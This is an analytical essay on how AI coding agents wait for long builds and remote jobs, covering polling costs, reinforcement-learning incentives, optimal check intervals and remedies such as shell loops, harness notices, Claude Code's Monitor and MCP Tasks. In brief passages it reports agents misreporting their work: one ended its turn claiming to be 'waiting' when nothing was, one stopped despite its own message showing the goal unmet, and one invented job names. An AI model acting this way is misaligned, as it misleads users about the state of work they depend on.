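Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that includes the twenty-minute build. Six succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0, so the average is 0.75. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. A successful attempt scores 0.25 above the average whether it checked the build 4 times or 240, so training reinforces both kinds of attempt equally.

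This alone doesn't push the model to check more. If failed attempts contain just as many checks as successful ones, training discourages checking as much as it encourages it. But an agent that ends its turn before the build finishes may miss an error and fail the task, while one that checks too often still succeeds. So the model learns to keep checking until the build finishes, and has no reason to learn to check less often.

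This argument is incomplete because training runs usually have limits. If an attempt may use only so many calls or so much history, an agent that polls heavily can run out before it finishes, and polling then lowers its reward. A limit on elapsed time would instead favor polling, since an agent that slept too long could miss the deadline. The outcome also depends on whether the training tasks included slow commands.

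### Training a model to make fewer calls

Training can change how often a model calls its tools. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained three openly available Qwen3.5 models to make fewer calls and tested them on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation over many steps. They make the same argument about rewards.

Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model made 8.26 tool calls per question. A separate model, given the whole attempt and the correct answer, labeled 61% of those calls removable, meaning that the agent could have dropped them or merged them with a neighboring call. Those labels depend on hindsight, since a search that finds nothing may have been reasonable when the agent made it, and so may a check that finds a build still running.

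Ye and colleagues set a budget of calls for each training task. A judge model took a successful attempt at the task and reduced it to its essential steps, and the number of those steps, between three and five, became the budget. The reward for each later attempt was:

V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is 1 for a correct answer, and a wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence the agent found. The term u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent missed. A call that exactly repeats an earlier one counts twice. The factor γ sets how sharply the reward falls as calls increase.

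For a task with a budget of four calls and γ set to 1, a correct answer with all the evidence earns 1.00 if the agent used four calls, 0.62 if it used eight different ones, and 0.52 if it used twelve. A correct answer always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns less, so the model can't increase its reward by making fewer calls if that makes its answer wrong.

During training, some prompts carried a "low" effort tag, which raised the penalty for each call, and others carried a "high" tag, which lowered it. The same trained model could then work in either mode. The table shows the mean number of calls per question and the share of correct answers.

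| Model | Before training | Trained, low effort | Trained, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.27 calls, 27.5% | 5.01 calls, 31.9% | 7.60 calls, 31.9% |
| 9B | 8.26 calls, 40.2% | 3.42 calls, 39.8% | 4.44 calls, 43.8% |
| 27B | 10.66 calls, 51.3% | 5.20 calls, 57.4% | 6.12 calls, 54.7% |

At low effort, the 9B model made 59% fewer calls with almost no change in accuracy. On four other sets of questions, its accuracy fell in both modes. On 2Wiki, for example, it dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. Most of these sets need only two steps, so they leave few calls to cut. Accuracy at the other two sizes did not fall significantly.

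More than half of the 9B model's reduction on GAIA came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls. Nearly all of those attempts had given a wrong answer. Before training, 17.6% of the model's attempts ended in at least three near-identical calls with near-identical results. This would look much like polling in a log, but repeating a web search rarely turns up anything new, whereas a build eventually finishes.

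The study also comes closest to testing the effect of prompt wording. When the prompt stated a call budget, without any training, the 9B model made slightly more calls (8.50) and its accuracy fell to 35.4%. Adding the low-effort tag with the sentence "Prefer fewer tool calls; stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient" reduced calls to 7.01 and accuracy to 37.0%. These were general instructions to limit calls, given to a small model, so a specific rule against polling might work better on a larger one.

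The tasks were web research, with no background processes to wait for. Ye and colleagues' reward would need changes before it could teach a model to wait. A status check usually has the same wording each time, so every check after the first would count double, including the one that finds the build finished. The penalty also levels off. With a budget of four calls, an attempt with 40 calls and one with 400 would get almost the same reward, so training would do little to make the model cut its checks from 400 to 40.

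Penalizing calls can also go too far. Ye and colleagues compared their method with OTC-PO, an earlier method that judges each attempt against the shortest correct attempt in its group. With OTC-PO, the 27B model ended up making 0.01 calls per attempt. A coding agent doing the equivalent would report on a build without ever looking at the result.

### What is known about commercial models

OpenAI says it trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it could run tests repeatedly until they passed. This documents an incentive to keep working until the tests pass, but not an incentive to poll, because OpenAI does not disclose whether the reward included a penalty for tokens, calls or time.

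The reward used to train later models may well have included such a penalty. OpenAI advertises its newer Codex models as using fewer "thinking tokens", the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it acts, but doesn't explain how it achieved this. If it penalized only thinking, a model could reduce the penalty by thinking less at each check while checking just as often.

Training may also strengthen the effect of instructions. OpenAI trained its Codex models to closely follow the instruction files in a user's project, and a model trained this way will probably also follow an instruction to "persist".

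Ye and colleagues found removable calls in 86% of the 9B model's attempts and 80% of the 27B model's in a separate sample, and they take this similarity as evidence that the training objective is the cause. But both models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and may share much else, including training data. Ye and colleagues also cite research that found a bias toward calling tools in models that had not yet been trained as agents, so the habit may already exist before agent training and persist because the reward doesn't depend on the calls a model makes.

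The idea that commercial agents poll because their training never penalized it is therefore a conjecture. An AI lab could test it by giving a model the same slow builds before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness and prompt, and counting the checks. Outside researchers could do the same with an open model, and could add a small penalty per check in one version of the training to see whether the polling stops.

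## When is checking the right thing to do?

Training or instructions might stop an agent from checking at all. The agent would then sometimes wait for a result that never arrives, because notifications can fail and some problems show up only when the agent looks.

### What a check can find

A notification usually means that a process has ended, which is enough to catch a build that fails in its first seconds and stops. In a harness without notifications, the agent has to check early to catch that failure promptly. If it first checks after twenty minutes, it loses nearly all of that time.

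Other problems don't end the process. An installer may stop at a question such as "Continue? (y/n)" that nobody is going to answer, or a test may hang. *SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the proposal for the Tasks feature of the Model Context Protocol, defines the status "input_required" for a task that needs an answer before it can go on. An ordinary terminal command has no such status, so the agent has to read the output and recognize the question.

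Partial results can be useful too. Bansal and Chang describe Amazon's internal test system, which runs suites of thousands of tests. Agents using it could not look into a failure until the whole suite had finished, which could take hours. With access to partial results, an agent could start investigating the first failure while the other tests ran.

An early check costs little compared with what it can save. Suppose one check costs 2.6 cents and the agent makes it 30 seconds into the twenty-minute build. Finding a problem then instead of at the end saves 19.5 minutes. At $1 an hour, that time is worth about 33 cents, so the check pays for itself if one build in twelve has such a problem. If a person whose time is worth $60 an hour is waiting, the check pays for itself even if only one build in 750 does.

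More money is at risk in a training run. If the machines cost $30 an hour and the run goes wrong after ten minutes, an agent that first checks after ten hours wastes about $295. Checking once an hour would limit the waste to about $25. Ten checks would cost only $10, even if the cache had expired before each one and each cost a dollar.

An agent has to check on work that its harness can't track, such as a CI run or a remote queue. Claude Code's instructions against polling, reprinted in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, make an exception for such work and advise a delay "matched to how fast that state actually changes". An agent may also have to check for events that the harness could report but doesn't. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated environments that change while the agent works, a policy lists the events that trigger notifications. If new messages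 aren't on the list, the agent learns about them only by opening the inbox.

### Ending the turn too soon

An agent can also check too little. Bansal and Chang describe a "deep research" tool that sends several agents to gather and summarize information, which can take a long time. Its developers had split it into two tools, one to start a report and one to fetch its status or result. The agent sometimes checked once, found the report unfinished, and ended its turn, claiming to be "waiting". It could not resume until the user sent another message.

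Bansal and Chang give no counts and don't name the model, so this shows that the error happens but not how often. If an agent has no other work and no tool that can wait long enough, it can only check again or end its turn. If it is also told not to check, it can only end its turn. Unless a notification will wake the agent, nothing is then waiting for the report, whatever the agent told the user.

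The result may even disappear before the user returns. A server usually stores a finished result for only a limited time, and Bansal and Chang point out that the server's operator can't predict when an agent that has stopped like this will retrieve it.

The same agent can check too often and still stop too early. Maldaner and colleagues included 20 tasks in which the event never happened, so the agent had to keep watching until time ran out. GPT-5.4 did this in 19 of them with the tool that monitored the page, but in only 14 with the sleep tool. In some runs it stopped even though its own final message showed that the condition had not been met, such as "I checked the chats and did not find any conversation" of the kind the user wanted. Telling this agent to check less could have made it stop even sooner. The older GPT-4o kept watching in all 20 tasks with the sleep tool, though a model that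 rarely detects events would also do well on these tasks.

### When the notification never comes

Wake-ups can fail even in a system built around them. Hunt and colleagues designed a shared task board on which a model called the Board Keeper reads each waiting agent's note and selects the agents that an event concerns. They tested this on 300 simulated boards, with a small commercial model as the Keeper. Each board held four to seven waiting tasks, including a decoy that differed slightly from the real job, such as removing duplicate customer records instead of adding data to them. An agent was waiting for the event on 250 of the boards, and nobody was waiting for it on the other 50.

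The Keeper woke the right agent for 241 of the 250 events and never woke the wrong one. It missed the other nine (3.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 6.7%). Each miss would leave an agent waiting forever. Hunt and colleagues did not investigate what caused the misses. A simple keyword-matching program missed 132 of the 250.

The 3.6% comes from interpreting prose, so it shouldn't be applied to a harness that tracks a process by its number. The test was also easy, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, and a board with hundreds of waiting tasks might produce more misses.

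Another failure depends on timing. Suppose an agent starts a build and, in its next model call, asks for a notification when the build ends. If the build fails after two seconds, it may end before the agent makes the request, and a harness that reports only future events will never send the notification. Programmers call this a lost wake-up. Operating systems prevent it by checking the condition and going to sleep in a single step that nothing can interrupt. An agent can't do that, because several seconds of model output may separate the two.

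Hunt and colleagues address the problem by waking the Keeper whenever an agent starts to watch a task. The Keeper then compares the board with the events it already has and reports anything the agent has missed. They list "no lost wakeup" among the board's guarantees, but this is too strong because the Keeper is a model and can miss an old event, just as it missed nine new ones.

Notifications also get lost between services. Kawazoe's *Why your long-running AI agent feels broken (even when it isn't)* describes a product that turns requirements documents into development plans. When a plan was ready, one service notified another through a webhook. One webhook failed silently during a software update, and the first fallback check wasn't due until fifteen minutes after the request. The user saw nothing happen in that time and reported that the plan generator was broken.

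A slow fallback check covers all these cases because it reads the current state and doesn't depend on a message arriving. Claude Code's instructions for recurring tasks recommend scheduling one at least 1,200 seconds ahead, in case the work "hangs or never notifies". *Two-Path Status Verification for Outbound Enterprise Messaging Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar design for business messages, in which an ordinary program checks only those whose status hasn't changed within the expected time.

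Suppose the twenty-minute build starts in the evening, and the agent schedules a fallback check at 40 minutes. The harness cancels the check if the notification arrives. If the notification fails, the agent learns the result 20 minutes late. Without the fallback, it might learn eight hours late, when the user returns. If delay costs $1 an hour and the notification failure rate is 3.6%, the expected cost of delay is 29 cents without the fallback and about 1 cent with it. The fallback adds almost no model cost, since it replaces the call that the notification should have started.

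The fallback also needs to give up at some point. In Kawazoe's original code, the last unsuccessful check left the plan marked as in progress, so the user couldn't see a result or try again.

A notification may arrive and still be wrong. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 jobs that one agent had passed to another on a live board. Three had failed, one of them on its first model call, but all 16 were marked as done because the system marked a job that way whenever its worker stopped. An agent should therefore check the result itself before reporting success.

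### How long to wait between checks

When an agent does have to poll, it can choose the interval by weighing the cost of checks against the cost of delay. As before, waiting for a job of length T with a pause of p between checks takes about T/p checks and delays the result by p/2 on average. If each check costs k and each second of delay costs d, the expected cost is:

kT/p + dp/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change with p is zero:

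−kT/p² + d/2 = 0, so p = √(2kT/d)

For the twenty-minute build, T is 1,200 seconds. We use $0.026 for k, which is the price given earlier for reading the cached history and writing the request on Claude Fable 5.2, excluding the quarter of a cent for storing new tokens. If a person whose time is worth $60 an hour is waiting, d is about 1.7 cents a second and the best interval is 61 seconds. If delay costs only $1 an hour, the best interval is 474 seconds, or about eight minutes.

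| Time between checks | Cost of checks | Total, delay at $60 an hour | Total, delay at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | $10.40 | $10.43 | $10.40 |
| 1 minute | $0.52 | $1.02 | $0.53 |
| 4 minutes | $0.13 | $2.13 | $0.16 |
| 8 minutes | $0.07 | $4.07 | $0.13 |
| 20 minutes | $0.03 | $10.03 | $0.19 |

Even when a person is waiting, checking every three seconds costs slightly more than checking once every twenty minutes. Three seconds would be the best interval only if delay cost about $25,000 an hour.

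The agent doesn't need to find the exact best interval, since one twice or half as long raises the total by only 25%. For a job four times as long, the best interval is only twice as long.

The $60 figure applies only if the person is held up waiting for the result. Someone who has moved on to other work loses much less from a late result, so a longer interval between checks is better.

The formula leaves out several things:

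- **The growing history.** The cost of rereading earlier checks favors longer intervals, but near the optimum it adds only about a cent for twenty checks.
- **Cache expiry.** With a five-minute cache, each check in the eight-minute row would cost about a dollar instead of 2.6 cents. The agent should therefore stay just under five minutes, which costs only about 2 cents more than the table's figure for eight.
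- **The likely duration.** The formula spreads checks evenly over the whole job, but early checks are unlikely to find a build finished if it usually takes twenty minutes.

Knowing the likely duration can save the most. Suppose earlier builds took between 18 and 22 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely. The agent can wait 18 minutes and then check until the build ends. For a range of width W, it makes about W/2p checks on average, and the best interval becomes √(kW/d). With a person waiting, that is about 19 seconds. The agent then makes around six checks, at a total cost of about 32 cents, less than a third of the $1.02 in the table. One early check for problems may still be worthwhile.

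Claude Code's instructions for scheduling a wake-up use the likely duration in a similar way. For a CI run of about eight minutes, they recommend sleeping for about 270 seconds twice instead of checking every minute. This saves six checks, which is a good choice when nobody is waiting, but slightly worse when someone whose time is worth $60 an hour is. The second check comes about a minute after the run ends, and that delay brings the total cost to about $1.05. Checking every minute would cost about 71 cents, including an average delay of 30 seconds.

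### When intervals should lengthen

Many programs wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt, often doubling the interval. Programmers mostly use this technique, called backoff, when retrying requests to a service that may be overloaded, so that the service has time to recover. Kawazoe points out that this reason doesn't apply to checking on a healthy job, because waiting longer doesn't help the job finish.

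Whether the interval between checks should lengthen depends on how much longer the job is likely to run, given how long it has already run. A build that usually takes twenty minutes is nearer its end after fifteen, so the agent should check more often then. A colleague's reply may be equally likely at any moment, so a fixed interval suits that wait. Lengthening intervals suit a job that could take anything from seconds to hours. If such a job has already run for an hour, it may well run for another, and learning the result a few minutes late matters less.

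Backoff can cause long delays if the interval has no upper limit. An agent that starts with one minute and doubles the wait each time checks after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. The twenty-minute build would have been finished for eleven minutes before the agent noticed. With a maximum of four minutes between checks, the agent would notice after three minutes but would make two more checks.

Kawazoe's new schedule shows the same tradeoff. The old one checked after 15 minutes and then every 5. The new one checks after 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17 minutes, then every 8. If the webhook fails for a 30-second job, the user now gets the result half a minute after the job finishes, instead of more than 14 minutes after.

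Kawazoe says a failed webhook is now noticed within two minutes at worst, but this holds only for jobs that finish within five minutes. Most jobs take between ten and twenty. If their finishing times are spread evenly over that range, the average delay after a failed webhook rises from 2.5 minutes to 4.4. An ordinary program makes these checks, so they use no tokens. Checking every minute throughout would have served users better with few extra resources.

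Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, tested several schedules in simulated weeks. An agent had instructions that depended on outside events, such as releasing an order when its inspection status changed to "passed", and had to decide when to check for those events. It could make only 10 or 21 checks a week, while checking everything relevant would have taken about 209. The best policy was a small statistical model that Di and colleagues trained on schedules chosen with hindsight.

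Checking at fixed intervals needed 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks as the learned policy to match its accuracy and timeliness. A schedule that concentrated some checks around the times when events were due needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many. Adding backoff to that schedule didn't help. With the smaller allowance, the schedule still needed 1.5 times as many checks as the learned policy, and with the larger one, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 1.4.

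These were simulated office tasks, not builds, and the agent often had some idea of when an event was due. With 31 or more checks a week, planning ahead no longer gave an advantage, because the agent didn't have to save checks for later. A coding agent waiting for one build usually has no limit on checks, but it often has a record of how long the last build took, which is just as useful as having some idea of when an event is due.

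## Which remedies work, and what do they give up?

A good schedule or a longer wait window, like the five minutes in Codex, reduces the number of checks, but every check still requires a model call. With both of these, and with instructions against polling, the model still manages the wait. Other remedies move that job to a shell script, the harness, or the software that connects an agent to a remote service. Another gives the model something else to do until the result arrives.

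### A loop in the shell

The simplest remedy needs only a terminal tool. The agent starts the build in the background and has the shell save its exit code:

```
(make > build.log 2>&1; echo $? > build.exit) &
```

It then waits for that file with a loop, inside one blocking call:

```
until [ -s build.exit ]; do sleep 5; done
cat build.exit; tail -n 20 build.log
```

Every five seconds, the shell checks whether the file build.exit exists and isn't empty. When the build ends, the loop stops and the shell prints the exit code and the last twenty lines of the log. The shell makes all 240 checks during the twenty-minute build, so the model doesn't have to make any. Hunt and colleagues simulated a plain script that worked in much the same way, and its token use stayed flat however long the job lasted.

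Some harnesses steer the model toward such loops. In December 2025, Coder restored a rule in its coding-agent application, mux, that rejects any command starting with "sleep" (ammar-agent, 2025). The model gets an error message suggesting `while ! condition; do sleep 1; done` instead. "sleep 600" lasts ten minutes even if the build fails after two seconds, while the loop ends about a second after its condition is met. The rule checks only the start of the command, so a model could presumably still write "echo waiting; sleep 600".

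The same change gave mux a tool for reading a background command's output, which waits up to 15 seconds for new output. ammar-agent points out that one ten-second call replaces ten calls at one-second intervals, though this is a calculation rather than a count from real sessions. The stated aim was to stop polling from cluttering the display. A silent twenty-minute build would still take 80 of these calls, which would cost about $2.44 for the Fable 5.2 agent in the earlier example. A build that prints output would take more calls, because the tool returns as soon as new output arrives. If the build prints a line every two seconds, each call lasts about two seconds.

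Shell loops mostly go wrong when the condition doesn't match what the agent wants to know:

- A loop that waits for the word "SUCCESS" in the log never ends if the build fails.
- A loop that searches the full command lines of running processes for "make" can find its own command line, and then it never ends either.
- If yesterday's build left a build.exit file behind, the loop above ends at once and the agent reads yesterday's result.

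The agent can avoid all of these problems by deleting old files first, testing for any way the process can end, and limiting the number of rounds. A loop of 360 rounds, with five seconds between them, stops after half an hour.

The tool's time limit can still cut the loop short, as it did in the logs that Yang and colleagues examined. The model also receives no output until the loop ends, so it can't respond if a build stops to wait for input. Running the loop in the background avoids the time limit, but then something has to call the model again when the loop ends.

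### Messages from the harness

Claude Code sends a notice when a background command ends. This also works for a build on a remote server that Claude Code can't track. Claude can run a background loop that checks the server until the build ends, and Claude Code sends the notice when the loop exits.

Whether Claude can safely end its turn while it waits depends on which agent started the command. According to Anthropic, a background command started from the main conversation keeps running after Claude's final reply. But when a foreground subagent (one the main agent waits for before continuing) gives its final response, Claude Code stops that subagent's background commands. A foreground subagent that started the twenty-minute build and ended its turn to wait for the notice would therefore stop the build.

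A completion notice also arrives only at the end, which is too late for a test suite that failed in its first minute and has an hour to go. Claude Code's Monitor tool, which Anthropic added in April 2026, can report such a failure while the suite is still running. It runs a script in the background, and each line the script prints becomes a message in the conversation. For a build, the script might follow the log and print only the lines that contain errors. For a CI run, it might check the status every 30 seconds and print a line only when the status changes. In the release note, Anthropic suggests using Monitor to follow a training run "without a Bash sleep loop holding the turn open".

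### What a noisy filter costs

Monitor saves money only if the script prints little, because each message can start another model call over the whole history.

Suppose the twenty-minute build compiles 640 files and prints a line for each. Each message adds 50 tokens, and Claude answers with another 50. If the agent has the same 100,000 tokens of cached history as before, the first message costs 2.3 cents on Fable 5.2:

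- 2 cents to read the history
- 0.1 cents to store 100 new tokens
- 0.2 cents for 50 tokens of output

Each later message costs 0.002 cents more than the one before.

| What the filter lets through | Messages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 640 | $18.81 |
| 40 warnings | 40 | $0.94 |
| Only the last line | 1 | $0.02 |

Without a filter, Monitor could cost more than checking every three seconds, which cost $15.40. Even the filter that passes 40 warnings costs more than checking once a minute, at $0.58.

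The first row is an upper bound, since messages that arrive during a model call probably reach Claude together in the next one. If each call took four seconds, Claude could make at most 300 calls in twenty minutes, and the total would be about $8.50. Lines that arrive within 200 milliseconds of each other also share a message, according to the blog post *claude code monitor tool*, so a fifty-line error report may trigger only one call.

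According to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide, Claude Code automatically stops monitors that produce too many events. This limits the cost but leaves the agent without the monitor.

A filter can also be too strict. One that passes only lines containing "ERROR" will pass nothing if the build fails with "undefined reference", a common message when a program calls a function that the build can't find. The agent then can't tell the failure from steady progress. It is safer for the agent to run the build as an ordinary background command and use Monitor only for early updates, because the completion notice will arrive even if the filter misses the error.

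The script can also cause failures. According to the guide, a filtering program may hold lines back for minutes unless the script makes it pass each one on immediately, and a single network error can end a script that polls a remote service. Monitors also have a time limit unless Claude makes them persistent. jc-aiwiki's *monitor tool*, another unofficial page, puts the default limit at five minutes and the maximum at an hour. With the default, the monitor would stop fifteen minutes before the build ended.

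Anthropic doesn't offer Monitor to customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, or to those who have turned telemetry off. Monitor can also listen to a server that sends events over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. This removes the need for a polling script, but Claude Code blocks these connections to private network addresses, which would rule out many companies' internal build servers.

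Anthropic has published no figures on how many checks or tokens Monitor saves. The closest measurement is the web test by Maldaner and colleagues. In that test, a page-monitoring tool cut costs sharply by calling a model only to judge changes, much as a well-filtered monitor would.

### Tasks in the Model Context Protocol

Completion notices work within one product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could make waiting work the same way across products, because it standardizes how an agent's software (the client) calls tools on a separate server. A company might offer its test system or build service as an MCP server.

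Before November 2025, MCP had no standard way to start a long job and collect the result later. Developers got around this by splitting a slow tool into three, one to start the job, one to get its status, and one to get its result. The model had to call them in the right order and decide how often to check the status. In their proposal for the Tasks feature, Bansal and Chang call this polling "both unnecessarily expensive and inconsistent", because it takes prompt engineering to get an agent to poll at all.

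The proposal's evidence is mostly about inconsistency. Besides the research agent that checked once and gave up, it describes an Amazon team that split its code-migration tool in this way and then had to debug a model that invented job names when it hadn't listed the jobs first. The proposal gives no figures for its claim that repeated checks are expensive, but the model rereads a long history at each check, which supports the claim.

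Tasks moves the polling from the model to the client. In the current version, it works like this:

1. The client calls a tool and declares that it can handle tasks.
2. If the server expects the job to be slow, it returns a task ID, a status and a suggested polling interval instead of the result.
3. The client asks for the status at about that interval.
4. When the job ends, the server includes the result in its reply, and the client can pass it to the model.

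The client, an ordinary program, makes the requests instead of the model, so they use no tokens. At the five-second interval used in the official examples, it would make 240 requests during the twenty-minute build.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification defines five states: "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" and "cancelled". "Failed" covers only errors in the protocol itself. A tool that ran and reported an error counts as "completed", so a server might mark a broken build as completed, and the client has to read the result as well as the status.

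The suggested interval is more useful than a fixed one because the server can change it during the job. A build server whose builds take about twenty minutes could suggest 15 minutes at first and 30 seconds near the end. Clients should follow the suggestion but don't have to, and the server may limit those that poll more often.

### The redesign and the slow adoption

Tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version of MCP as an experimental feature. Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *SEP-2663*, proposed a redesign after developers had tried to implement it. They identified three problems:

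- A client had to look up which tools accepted tasks before it could request one, and this was easy to get wrong.
- If a job needed input partway through, the client had to open a connection that stayed blocked until the whole job finished. This brought back the long blocking call that Tasks was meant to replace.
- A client could ask for a list of tasks, but many servers had no reliable way to tell which tasks belonged to which client.

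The July 2026 version moved Tasks out of the core protocol and into an optional extension. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, compares the two designs. The new one removes the list and replaces the lookup with a single declaration of support. The server decides which calls become tasks, and the client sends any input in a separate message while the job continues.

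Without a list, a client that loses a task's ID can't recover it through the protocol, even if the job is still running. The specification recommends that clients save the IDs to disk. In *MCP Tasks (async)*, a conference talk given before the redesign was final, Davis (2026) argues that saving them should be mandatory. An agent that crashed during an overnight job without saving the ID would have to start the job again.

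A task can also expire too early. In the 2025 proposal, the server kept a result for a set time after the job ended. The extension instead counts the time from when the server creates the task, and the server may mark the task as failed when that time runs out. The limit in Vaswani's demonstration is five minutes, which is plenty for a simulated report but would let a server mark the twenty-minute build as failed a quarter of the way through. Servers can set a longer limit, or none.

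Davis said so few agents supported Tasks because the specification was experimental, its design was about to change, and the client was hard to write. A client had to detect a broken connection, reconnect, and resume where it had left off, perhaps days later if a person had to approve something. Davis gave no count of clients, and he noted that FastMCP, a popular toolkit, already had some support. He works for Temporal, which sells software for keeping long processes alive through crashes, so he naturally dwelt on that difficulty. His reasons are still convincing, because a developer who built a client in early 2026 would soon have had to rebuild it.

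The *Tasks* guide for the Model Context Protocol's official Python library marks the original version as deprecated and due for removal, while the guide for the C# library describes a working version of the extension.

Even with full support, the protocol doesn't wake the model. Bansal and Chang leave that to the application that runs the agent. Chang and McCaffrey note that a client can hide the polling and return only the final result. For the model, this would be an ordinary blocking call, which uses no tokens during the wait but prevents other work. If the application instead gave the model the task ID and a tool for checking the task's status, the model would be polling again.

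Tasks also covers only tools on an MCP server, so it doesn't apply when an agent runs a build with its built-in terminal tool, as Claude Code and Codex normally do.

Davis is also concerned that if a million clients each poll for their own task, the server has to answer a stream of requests about jobs that haven't changed. These requests add to the server's load, not to anyone's token bill. Davis suggests a shared address where clients could learn which tasks have changed, but this is only an idea so far. The extension lets servers send notifications to clients that ask for them, but servers don't have to offer this.

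### Interim results

An agent loses less by waiting for a build if it can do other work in the meantime. Many model APIs make this difficult because they require a result for every tool call before the conversation can continue. Until the harness has a result, it can't pass on a new message from the user either.

Du, Yin and colleagues run agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, where a measurement or an analysis can take hours. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), they recommend that the harness run each slow tool in a separate thread and wait for a set time. If the tool finishes in that time, the model gets the result as usual. Otherwise, the harness returns an interim result with a job number, the status "executing" and a note that the final result will come later. When the tool finishes,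 the harness adds the result to the history as a new message with the same job number, and wakes the agent if it is idle.

Claude Code does something similar when a command reaches its time limit, but the method that Du and colleagues describe works for any slow tool, without rewriting the tools. They prefer it to separate tools for starting a job and checking its status, partly because those leave open "when and how often status should be queried". A model with no status tool can't check too often, but it also can't look in on a job that seems stuck unless it can reach the job another way.

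The harness holds the record of the job in memory, so a crash erases it and the agent can't tell whether the work finished. Repeating a measurement on a scientific instrument could waste hours or damage a sample. Du and colleagues advise keeping a separate permanent record for such jobs and checking it before starting anything again. They present all this as design advice and report no measurements of time or tokens saved.

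### Placeholders for results

*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncFC, a system that goes further by letting the model refer to a result before it exists. AsyncFC answers each tool call immediately with a "future", a placeholder for the eventual result, which the model can pass to another tool. If the model requests a file download and then a search of that file, the system accepts both requests immediately and runs the search when the download is complete. When the model can't continue without the actual result, it calls await_future and the system waits for the result, so the model has no reason to keep checking.

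Feng and colleagues tested AsyncFC with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The agent finished 1.40 times as fast as it did with ordinary tool calls, and it solved 79.3% of the tasks instead of 79.0%. Running the tool calls from each model response in parallel, without placeholders, made the agent only 1.04 times as fast. The researchers measured time but not tokens, and they note that AsyncFC sometimes needs more model calls than the ordinary method.

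They also give a formula for the largest possible speedup:

R = (M + T) / max(M, C)

M is the total time the model spends generating text, and T is the total time its tools take. C is the duration of the longest chain of tool calls in which each must wait for the one before. For a single twenty-minute build, T and C are both 20 minutes. If the model has four minutes of work that doesn't depend on the build, the speedup is at most 24/20, or 1.2. The maximum speedup for a single build is 2, which requires the model to have twenty minutes of other work.

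An agent gains nothing from overlapping work when all it has left to do is wait for the build. Feng and colleagues also tested web searches, where the steps depended on each other so strongly that the researchers combined tasks in pairs to give the system something to overlap. The speedup with the paired tasks was 1.26.

An agent that edits files during a build may change what it is building, so the result could describe a mixture of old and new code. AsyncFC prevents this by delaying tool calls that might conflict. In the SWE-bench tests, it treated any Python or test command as if it might touch every file in the project. This is safe, but few other tool calls can run during a long test suite. An agent without such protection could work on a separate copy of the code.

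*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit "pause" that a model can choose when it has nothing useful to do. The model then stops generating until new information arrives, instead of having to call another tool or end its turn. If it tries to pause when there is nothing to wait for, the harness returns an error.

The system is designed for voice assistants, so it also lets the model start work while the user is still speaking. With a commercial model from OpenAI, it cut the average time for one set of tasks from 7.6 seconds to 4.4, while accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. On another set, the average time fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.6, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0%. The gains come from the whole system, and the study doesn't measure how much the pause contributes.

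Small models needed training to work this way. On one set of questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for ordinary tool use answered 68.6% correctly in an ordinary harness but 33.4% in the new one. After training on examples that included pauses and late results, it reached 67.5%. The commercial model worked this way with examples in its prompt, so the largest current models may not need special training. But the tool calls in these tests took seconds, and nobody has tested whether a model would stay paused through a twenty-minute build.

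### Comparing the remedies

A background command with a completion notice is the best default for a coding agent waiting for a build on its own machine. Waiting this way uses no tokens and leaves the agent free to do other work, although the agent still needs to check occasionally in case the notice never comes. In a harness without notices, a shell loop with a deadline works nearly as well, as long as the tool lets it run long enough. MCP Tasks suits jobs on remote servers, and placeholders help mainly when the agent has plenty of independent work.

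Of these remedies, only the placeholder and pause systems have measured results with real models and tool calls, and those results cover speed, not the cost of waiting. The evidence for scripts and notices comes from a simulation, the web-monitoring tests and simple arithmetic. The developers of mux, Claude Code and MCP have not published counts of checks before and after a change.

| Remedy | Suitable waits | Support needed | Tokens while waiting | Typical failure | Evidence |
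|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell loop | Up to the tool's time limit | A terminal tool | None | The condition never comes true | Simulation by Hunt and colleagues; developer's word for mux |
| Completion notice | Any length, while the session lasts | The harness | None | The process hangs and never ends | Simulation of a similar script; vendor's word for Claude Code |
| Monitor | Any length, if persistent | Claude Code | None until the script prints | The filter passes too much or too little | Vendor's word; Maldaner and colleagues measured a similar tool on web pages |
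| MCP Tasks | Minutes to days, within the server's limit | Client and server | None, if the client polls | The client loses the task ID, or the task expires | Developers' arguments and cases; no measurements |
| Interim result | Minutes to hours | The harness | None after the model reads the interim result | A crash loses the record of the job | Design advice from Du and colleagues; no measurements |
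| Placeholders | Seconds to minutes, alongside other work | The harness | None during await_future | Everything depends on the missing result | Feng and colleagues measured speed but not tokens |
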